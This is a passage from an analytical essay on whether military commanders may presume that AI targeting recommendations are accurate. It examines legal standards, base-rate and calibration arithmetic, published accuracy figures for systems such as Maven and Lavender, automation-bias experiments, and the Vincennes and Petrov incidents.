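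Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, since nobody can put exact numbers on the values involved, and they decline to name a threshold. Taken literally, their figures could allow an attack on a target with a value of 100 when the chance that the identification is correct is only 28%. Results like this lead Haque to insist on a minimum of reasonable belief. Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque draws on ideas from outside the law and that their balance is closer to what states accept. Haque's minimum seems the safer rule for killing people. On either view, the commander has to consider the chance that the recommendation is wrong.

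### What the United States tells commanders

No published American rule adopts a presumption of accuracy, and the most detailed rules probably do not cover targeting aids. Those rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will function as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy.

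The directive also restricts how weapons that have passed the tests may be used. The heads of combatant commands must use them consistently with their design, testing, certification and approval, and other officials must monitor whether changes in a weapon or its surroundings call for new tests. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and data sources. For weapons, these requirements come close to allowing reliance only under tested conditions, although the directive does not specify when an operator may treat a particular output as true.

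The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that ranks sheds on a headquarters computer is probably outside its scope. Members of Congress seem to read it that way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

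In 2026, the White House also ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends that the update address AI that proposes courses of action to commanders, because it is unclear where such systems fall under the existing definitions.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, likewise finds a regulatory gap in the use of AI to develop targets, and no express American standard for AI across targeting as a whole. Officials often promise "a human in the loop" instead, but DiNapoli objects that this phrase sets no minimum for what the human must do. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only supervises it if the loop covers just speed and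 distance.

The phrase "in the loop" neither permits nor forbids a presumption of accuracy, because it also covers an officer who approves every entry on a target list without opening any. DiNapoli proposes "meaningful human control" as the standard for AI in targeting and argues that the department already applies it in a disjointed form.

The revised US doctrine on joint targeting might settle whether the presumption is allowed, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the department had approved the revision in April. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, says that a human operator starts each action under the existing procedures, whereas under the revision AI would start some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do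 not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still decide on the use of force.

*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an explainer by the software company SoftwareSeni, describes a bigger change, in which commanders supervise the system's recommendations instead of approving each attack in advance. It says they can veto a recommendation but sometimes have only a few seconds to do so.

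These accounts differ on what must happen before an attack on the shed. If AI may only start a step such as collecting more images, an officer still needs a reason to attack. If the attack goes ahead unless an officer vetoes it, the force has in practice adopted a presumption of accuracy, because doing nothing has the same effect as accepting the recommendation. The defence official's statement fits the first account better. Until the Pentagon releases the text, outsiders cannot tell which steps AI may start, what supervision involves, or what evidence would require the process to stop.

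An older American manual suggests what such a text might contain. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the 230-page manual, then newly disclosed, which sets out procedures for identifying and approving targets. The manual warns that failures of "due diligence" in developing targets could have strategic repercussions. Accepting a list unexamined is hard to reconcile with due diligence, but the manual predates current systems, and the new doctrine may define diligence differently.

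The protection these rules give also depends on staff who can find contrary evidence. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Secretary Pete Hegseth for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Removing such people leaves the Manual's wording unchanged but makes it less likely that anyone will tell a commander about the family beside the shed or question the phone match.

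### Australian and Israeli rules

Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 neither adopts nor rejects a presumption of accuracy. It requires AI use to be lawful, to follow values-based principles and to have proportionate controls. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, points out that neither the policy nor published doctrine sets the standard for commanders who act on AI recommendations.

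The article describes a commander who has 90 seconds, at 2:47 in the morning, to decide whether to authorise a strike. The targeting model, supplied by a coalition partner, gives a confidence of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, puts an improvised question to the partner's intelligence staff, and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the article attributes this to luck because the commander had to invent the procedure on the spot.

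The case is a problem for any presumption that depends on approval, because the partner may have approved the model after technical tests alone. Australia has joined *Additional Protocol I*, and its commander is bound by Australian law. The partner's approval is some evidence that the model works, but the commander must still resolve doubt in favour of civilian status.

Allied standards would not help much either. The United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the American directive has similar wording on human judgement. These standards address the human's part in the decision but do not specify how much weight a commander should give a score of 0.94.

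The Cove's article proposes questions for the legal officer to ask before a strike, starting with whether the force can establish that the target is lawful on verification "independent of the AI". A unit that adopted this question would be rejecting the presumption of accuracy. The article also suggests flagging recommendations if the model has recently changed or its training data are suspect, but the flag would change only the documentation and later review, and the strike could still go ahead. The two proposals are compatible if the independent evidence is strong enough to justify the strike without the model. If it isn't, a recent change in the model should affect more than the documentation and review. These proposals are suggestions for units to try, not official doctrine.

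Israeli accounts come closest to explicitly rejecting the presumption. According to *JUSTICE*, the Israeli military confines AI to the intelligence-gathering phase, early in the targeting process. Later stages include corroboration, and legal advisers verify both the factual claims and the lawfulness of the attack. Lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets in a "Target Room", and *JUSTICE* adds that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

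The commander must first consider the underlying sensor data, the timestamps on images and the intercepted communications, and then apply professional discretion. For the shed, an officer following this procedure should notice that the phone match was a year old. The staff would use the recommendation to decide where to look, and the evidence they found there would have to overcome the presumption of civilian status. In a 2024 statement quoted in The Cove, the Israeli military similarly described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

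This safeguard is stronger if corroboration must come from evidence the software has not already used, but *JUSTICE* does not specify whether it must. The article acknowledges that the speed at which AI suggests targets can seem incompatible with the duty to take precautions, and cites the military's procedures in response. Journalists' sources describe much shorter checks in Gaza, but the Israeli military disputes their accounts. The Cove article argues that even if the military's procedures were adequate, it has not documented them well enough for an independent review to confirm this.

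## What a test score says about a single target

If a commander may give a system's output only as much weight as its test record supports, someone has to work out how much that is. Suppose testers report that a program for spotting military vehicles is "95% accurate". The probability that a vehicle it flags is military could be 16% rather than 95%, even if the program and the tests are sound.

### Why 95% can mean 16%

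Testers describe such a program with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of military vehicles that it flags, and specificity is the share of civilian vehicles that it does not flag. They measure both by showing it vehicles whose status they already know. The commander needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of the program's flags that are right. That value depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of military vehicles among everything the program examines.

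Suppose the program watches 10,000 vehicles on the roads around a town, and 1% of them are military. With a sensitivity of 95%, it flags 95 of the 100 military vehicles. With a specificity of 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right. Most are wrong because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate produces many false flags.

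Closer to the front, 20% of the vehicles might be military. The same program would then flag 1,900 military vehicles and 400 civilian ones, and 83% of its flags would be right. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With these error rates, the positive predictive value, or the share of flags that are right, is 95% only if half the vehicles are military. Testers who use equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles will get this figure and may wrongly expect the same on the road.

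The word "accuracy" adds to the confusion because it often means the share of all answers that are right, including those about vehicles left alone. A program that labeled all 10,000 vehicles civilian would be 99% accurate but would never find a target.

Some arguments for using AI in particular places rest on base rates. Schuller (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, considers an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines, and notes that few civilians are at that depth. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss a similar argument about a war in the Pacific, that once merchant ships have had time to leave a declared area of sea, nearly everything still there would be hostile, so a crude detector might be good enough. The arithmetic is sound if the civilians have left, but testing the detector cannot confirm that they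 have.

On land, the force has to estimate the base rate, and a small error in that estimate can greatly change the share of flags that are right. If the planners around the town believe that 5% of vehicles are military, they will expect half the flags to be right. If the real figure is 1%, only one in six will be.

### What a second check adds

A second check can make a large difference. Suppose another sensor with the same sensitivity and specificity examines the 590 flagged vehicles, and its mistakes are unrelated to the program's. It also flags as military about 90 of the military vehicles and about 25 of the civilian ones. About 78% of the 115 vehicles that both systems flag are military.

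That result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the program flagged all 590 vehicles because an outdated register lists them as army property, and the second check uses the same register. The second check then confirms all 590, and the share that is military stays at 16%. If the register accounts for only 200 of the 495 false flags, the second check passes those 200 and about 15 of the other 295, so about 30% of the vehicles that pass both checks are military.

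This can happen in real targeting. Völkerrechtsblog cites press reports of an internal US investigation suggesting that outdated data led to a girls' school in Minab, Iran, being misidentified as a military base. Checking the target entry against the same data would not have revealed the error.

Repeated observations of one target can share the same error, even though they look like independent checks. The drone filmed the farm shed for nine days, but each day the same camera recorded the same tubes under the same tarpaulin. If the model misclassified pipe as rockets on the first day, it would probably do so on the other eight. Testers can similarly overstate their sample size by counting 3,000 video frames of ten lorries as 3,000 cases instead of ten.

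### Confidence scores

Many systems give each recommendation a score, such as the 0.91 for the shed. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 91 of every 100 recommendations scored 0.91 are correct. Testers can check this by grouping past recommendations by score and counting how many in each group were correct.

A score that nobody has checked in this way can be badly wrong. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported on an experimental US program for recognising missiles. Its training data came from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed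 the training data and thought the overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes, even if the images look the same. Suppose the shed model was calibrated on a test set in which half the sheds held rockets. A score of 0.91 corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Since the test set started at even odds, the evidence in the image raised the odds tenfold. If only one shed in 20 around the town holds rockets, the starting odds are one to 19. Multiplying by ten gives odds of about one to two, or a 35% chance of rockets. The earlier calculations about the tractor and the metal sensor treated 0.91 as the probability of rockets, which a commander could do only if testers had calibrated the score for sheds in that area.

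Even a well-calibrated score is an average over a group. For example, 100 sheds might all score about 0.9, and 90 of them hold rockets. In 80 of the sheds the tubes lie uncovered, and 78 of those sheds hold rockets. In the other 20 a tarpaulin covers the tubes, and only 12 hold rockets. The score is correct for the whole group, but a shed with a tarpaulin has only a 60% chance of holding rockets. Testers can report results for narrower groups, but each group contains fewer cases, so its figure is less certain.

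### Drift and deception

Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions come to differ from a system's training data. The tank model in Kuntz's example, trained on winter photographs, would lose accuracy in this way when used on camouflaged tanks in spring.

The model misses more tanks, which is a military problem, but its lower sensitivity also makes the remaining flags less trustworthy. If sensitivity falls from 95% to 50% around the town while specificity stays the same, the program flags 50 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so only 9% of its flags are right. If it also starts to mistake tractors under trees for tanks, that share falls further.

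Kuntz suggests training on several kinds of sensor data, because a vehicle with a tank's shape, metal content and heat signature is probably a tank, whatever the season. Businesses measure how much new inputs differ from the training data, and some replace their oldest data on a fixed schedule. Kuntz wants the armed forces to adopt these methods.

Comparing inputs would reveal the change of season, but it could miss a change in the base rate. If the enemy withdraws most of its vehicles from the town, so that only 20 of the 10,000 vehicles there are military, traffic looks much the same as before. The program now flags 19 military vehicles and 499 civilian ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags are right. A successful campaign can therefore make a system's recommendations less reliable by reducing the share of vehicles that are real targets.

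A tested error rate describes cases that testers selected, but an enemy trying to deceive the system can look for cases in which it fails and produce more of them. If a certain pattern of netting defeats the model in 2% of test images, the enemy can put that netting on every launcher. Kuntz also mentions an army that starts moving its troops in school buses. A model that labels those vehicles as buses is correct, but it misses their military use. If developers retrain it to flag buses, it will also flag the ones carrying children. Schmitt and Schauss expect countermeasures, some of them quite simple, to keep pace with new sensors, so testers would have to repeat their work as the enemy adapts.

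### Errors that recommendations share

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a system's errors are likely to occur separately or all together. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, usually between about 36 and 64 recommendations will be wrong. Now suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the developers mislabelled a whole class of objects, in which case all 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that otherwise none are. In both cases, the expected number of errors is 50 and each recommendation is 95% likely to be right, but in the second case the force runs a 5% risk that every recommendation is wrong.

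When many recommendations share a fault, a faster system produces more errors before anyone finds it. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. If a fault affects 2% of recommendations and takes a day to discover, it produces 20 wrong recommendations at the old rate and 100 at the new one.

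### Published figures

Armed forces publish little about how well their targeting aids perform, and most of the public figures are old. Many come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book is about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System.

The oldest figures date from Maven's first deployment of image-recognition software at the end of 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that a week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of the detections were wrong in early use in Somalia. Both could be true, because software that finds 80% of the vehicles in a video can still produce more false detections than correct ones, but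 neither account specifies what the testers counted.

Later models performed better in some places than in others. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, success rates of 70% in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that scores in Ukraine in 2022 fell to between 10% and 30%. The models could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off. Developers retrained them on satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the scores eventually recovered.

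These figures are dated, so they show how far performance can fall in a new setting but not how well current software works. No comparable figures are public for the versions that US forces used over Iran in 2026. Manson reports that newer models can sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea is still poor and that spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera. She also found that Maven's staff struggled to establish whether the algorithms were better than people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance.

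The public accuracy figure for Lavender is 90%. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call. Their unnamed sources said that the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and that its list at one point reached 37,000 people. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives.

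According to an extract from the investigation, reposted by iSideWith, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had already selected, and found that 90% of the results were right about affiliation with Hamas. That is a positive predictive value, so it already takes the base rate into account, and it implies about 3,700 mistakes in a list of 37,000. *When AI kills* (Barmettler, 2024), a post on a personal website, instead applies the base-rate calculation to this figure, assuming that the system is right about 90% of targets and 90% of civilians. If 1% of the people in an area are legitimate targets, only about 8% of those flagged would then be targets, which would mean about 34,000 mistakes in the same list.

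The 90% figure would still be a weak basis for presuming that any one name is correct. The staff checked affiliation, which does not always make someone a lawful target. Schmitt and Schauss think an attacker may target any member of an organised armed group, but the ICRC's guidance requires a continuous combat function. If the sample contained 300 people, the true share could easily be from 86% to 93%. The figure is also an average over a ranked list. If 97% of the names in the top half were right, only 83% of those in the bottom half would be. Ynet reports that the result nevertheless led the military to approve extensive use of the system.

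### Testing the staff and the software together

Most of these figures describe software, but people handle a recommendation before it reaches a commander. In August 2026, Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argued in Opinio Juris that tests should cover the model together with its data, interfaces, operators, command structure and tempo. Companies mostly test their models in controlled, static settings, and Shoker and Dorsey think those results reveal little about a headquarters where staff have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs.

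The vehicle example shows why tempo belongs in the test. Suppose analysts with an hour for each flag reject 95% of the false ones and keep 95% of the correct ones. About 78% of the vehicles they pass to the commander are military. If analysts using the same software, with the same test score, have only ten seconds for each flag, and they keep all the correct flags but reject only a fifth of the false ones, the commander receives 95 military vehicles and 396 civilian ones, and the military share falls to 19%.

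In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force had teams with and without AI match weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's options would not have worked, such as an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The general who described the exercise did not give an error rate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public that compares help from an algorithm with help from a human analyst in identifying targets. It notes that there is little research of this kind.

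Shoker and Dorsey make a similar complaint about a Pentagon claim that, during an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. Saving time does not show that the information was accurate. They want states to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law.

Staff, procedures and tempo change more often than software does, so a force cannot repeat a full trial each time a new analyst arrives. But it could test typical teams at several speeds and record the speed at which their performance became unacceptable. An approval based on one hour per flag would then not cover a headquarters that allowed ten seconds.

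### Whether the law could set a number

Software needs legal rules expressed as numbers, and *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that turning rules into technical parameters will gradually make the law itself more objective. Schuller thinks numerical standards suit some rules better than others. Whether an underwater object is an enemy submarine is a question of fact, so people can set a cutoff for how certain the machine must be. A rule such as the ban on unnecessary suffering would be much harder to express as a number. For performance in general, Schuller proposes a standard somewhere between human performance and perfection.

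A legal minimum for sensitivity and specificity would be the easiest to test, but it would not protect civilians consistently. Under a rule requiring 95% for both, the vehicle program would qualify for use around the town, even though five in six of its flags there are wrong. For 90% of those flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the program would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Near the front, 97.4% would be enough.

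A minimum positive predictive value makes more sense, because it measures the chance that a recommendation is right. But a force could meet it by mixing easy targets with hard ones. If a system recommends 900 tanks, all correctly, and 100 people, half of them wrongly, 95% of its recommendations are right. The minimum would have to apply separately to each type of target and setting.

It also takes a lot of testing to prove that a program meets a high standard. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers need to run it on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a single false flag. They would have to repeat this for every season, sensor and region that the approval covers.

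States are unlikely to agree on one number for all attacks, and the required certainty should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A modest minimum might be possible: if tests and a reasonable estimate of the base rate indicate that most recommendations of a certain kind are wrong, no commander should be able to presume that one of them is right. This minimum would exclude the program around the town until an independent check had improved its results. Meeting it would not justify an attack, since a recommendation with a 51% chance of being right is almost as likely to be wrong.

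Approval could support even a limited presumption only if its record gave the counts behind each percentage, separately for each type of target and setting, and described how testers established the right answers. The record would also need a table comparing confidence scores with results, figures for staff and software working together at a stated speed, and the date and software version. It would have to list the system's data sources too, because an analyst who does not know them cannot choose an independent check.

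The base rate is the hardest entry to supply. It depends on the operation, so the developers cannot measure it in advance, and it can change within a week as the enemy moves or civilians return. Intelligence staff would have to estimate it for each area and revise it during the campaign. If they can only estimate that 1% to 20% of the vehicles are military, the chance that a flagged vehicle is military is between 16% and 83%, and the commander needs other evidence before attacking.

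## Whether people notice when the machine is wrong

Other evidence can prevent a mistaken attack only if somebody notices it and acts on it. Suppose the software scores the farm shed 0.91 as a rocket store, but the drone footage shows a man connecting two of the tubes to a pump. An analyst who watches the footage and still approves the shed as a target shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, distinguishes this from complacency, in which the analyst assumes the system is working and never checks the footage. Overtrust can also lead people to overlook what a machine leaves out, such as a clinic beside the shed that the software did not mark.

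The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output even when there is good reason to think it right. General distrust of a machine does not help people tell which outputs are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and an analyst rejects 300 of the 1,000 at random. On average, that removes 30 wrong recommendations and 270 right ones. Of the 700 that remain, 70 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends testing people who use AI on both how often they catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

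### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

*What is Human in Judgment?* describes an experiment in May 2025 in which Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They always answered first, and in most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep their answer or switch.

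The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Those people had taken part in an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published in 2024. In the full sample of 9,000, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

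In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the public, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers allowed for this.

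Failing to switch to a correct AI answer was far more common, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion and conclude that it is the more frequent problem. That conclusion is doubtful because the 516 cadet trials seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, since all the easy rounds with AI advice would produce about that many trials. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would count as averse. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

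*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is closer to real targeting. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting aid in military use. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when relying on an intelligence officer than on the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars often assume it without testing it.

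This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's. It is weaker evidence about whether they notice mistakes, because an officer can approve fewer of the machine's targets and still approve the wrong ones. The same caution applies to explaining recommendations in more detail. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations made participants evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But in an earlier non-military study cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

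The Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* tested whether on-screen labels would change decisions to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera. Some films had labels like those of an image-recognition system, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to their decisions, though a sample this small could have missed a moderate effect.

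*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same experiments, limits the result to straightforward situations in which people trust their own eyes. That trust was sometimes misplaced, since the published estimates, read as an ordinary logit model, imply that in the clearer version of one scene the trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he held a camera. Correct labels did not noticeably help. The team had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored them altogether.

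Results from other professions are just as mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites studies in which doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion, and others in which judges ignored helpful bail recommendations. It also cites a review that found under-reliance more common overall than over-reliance.

An older finding, from a 2016 review, matters more for approved systems. Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its users catch 60, while a better system makes ten errors in the same number and its users catch one. The better system still leads to fewer mistaken attacks, nine instead of 40. But its users catch only a tenth of its errors, so they would rarely rebut a presumption that it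 is accurate, even though the rules allow them to.

### From the laboratory to combat

The West Point experiment probably underestimates automation bias in a headquarters. Its AI was wrong about half the time. An approved system should be right much more often, and users can grow complacent over months of good results. The cadets also had only one task, and Coco notes that overtrust is more common when people must monitor a machine while doing other work, or when the machine leaves them little to do.

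People have acted on a machine's mistakes in combat. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an Iraqi missile. The operators had about a minute to override the system but trusted it, partly because of poor training, and both airmen died. Press accounts of approvals within seconds in Gaza, which the Israeli military disputes, also fit poorly with the caution of the Israeli participants. But fear of killing civilians may make officers more careful in war than in a survey. The experiments show that neither bias is inevitable, but their percentages cannot be used as error rates for a real targeting cell.

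### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

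Standing orders labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". About three minutes after the airliner took off, an operator read a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and reported the aircraft as an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code, only a different one. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment kept picking up signals from the distance of the airfield until someone adjusted it by hand.

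Several pieces of evidence suggested that the aircraft was not an F-14. The ship's radar showed it climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgment. An operator on a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged it to be an Iranian pilgrimage flight. Two of the frigate's crew remembered this assessment, but the officer they said they had told did not.

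Another operator on the *Vincennes* kept reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although his own screen showed it climbing. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Captain Rogers was watching a large display that could not show altitude. He had already held his fire once, at 20 miles, because he had no electronic confirmation that the aircraft was a fighter. With less than a minute left to decide, he fired, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

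Medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story misperceives data that do not fit it. *The Vicennes incident* examines another possibility, a mix-up of computer-assigned track numbers. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131 early in the flight, and a British ship then used 4474 for an aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who called up 4474 after that would have seen accurate data for the other aircraft.

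The official record does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the disaster was a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this required human judgement. The crew mostly trusted one another, and they gave too much weight to one electronic reading, the transponder code, and too little to another, the altitude.

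Crowe and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, both defended Rogers but disagreed about the false reports of descent. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the matter, given the other uncertainties and the very short time left. He also doubted that the mistaken F-14 identification was critical, because without it the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. Crowe thought Rogers had every right to suspect a link with the gunboats "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." If Crowe was right, the "assumed hostile" label did more damage than either mistake. It worked as a presumption that put the burden of persuasion on anyone who thought the aircraft was civilian, and they had only a few minutes to meet it. Crist ordered a correction to the rule that applied this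 label to every track from Iran.

### Petrov, 1983

Five years earlier, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had faced a similar rule. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow when the computers reported an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert "highest". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said the protocol required him to decide from the computer readouts. But the radar operators, who had only a supporting role under the protocol, could see no missiles. He was also suspicious because the alert was so strong and clear. It had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that was possible.

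Stanislav Petrov reported the Soviet system's missile warning as a malfunction, and knew he had been right 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. According to an interview in TIME, a blinding light had hit the centre of the system's "eye". In the Los Angeles Times article *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said that he had no time to think about starting a world war and "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was".

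Petrov's case, often cited to show that a human can catch a machine's mistake, does not show how often this happens. He believed that his colleagues, whom the army had trained to obey, would have raised the alarm. He was not sure the alert was false, but he refused to rely on it once there was credible evidence against it. On the *Vincennes*, an officer raised a similar doubt by suggesting that the aircraft was commercial, but this did not change the outcome.

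It helped Petrov that nobody was shooting at him and that the radar operators, a separate source, reported directly to him. But he still had to breach his instructions to give their report its proper weight. A presumption of accuracy that required proof of error would put an analyst who doubted the machine in the same position.

### Whether the word "presume" would matter

The West Point experiment partly tested this. It described some advisers, human and AI, as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and others as still in testing. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of cases with the first description and 4.6% with the second. The young civilians switched at nearly the same rate with both, 11.7% and 11.4%.

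One sentence about testing nearly doubled how often the cadets gave up their own answer. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory a tested system usually does deserve more trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

A presumption would go further than a description by directing how staff use the advice. The researchers warn that procedures instructing personnel to trust algorithms more than their accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no operator is biased. An analyst who approved the shed under such a procedure would be following it, so training against automation bias would not help.

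A force could test the wording of a presumption before adopting it by giving two groups of analysts the same 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. It would tell one group to presume that the recommendations are correct and the other to treat them as unconfirmed leads. It would need to count both the errors each group caught and the correct recommendations each group rejected.

### What might help

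Warning people that a system can fail does not seem to be enough. Coco describes experiments in which pilots put too much trust in automated systems, such as engine-fire detectors, even though they knew the systems were fallible. The Australian trainees were also warned, and they disregarded good and bad labels alike. The cadets' results suggest that broader education may work better, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that training made the difference.

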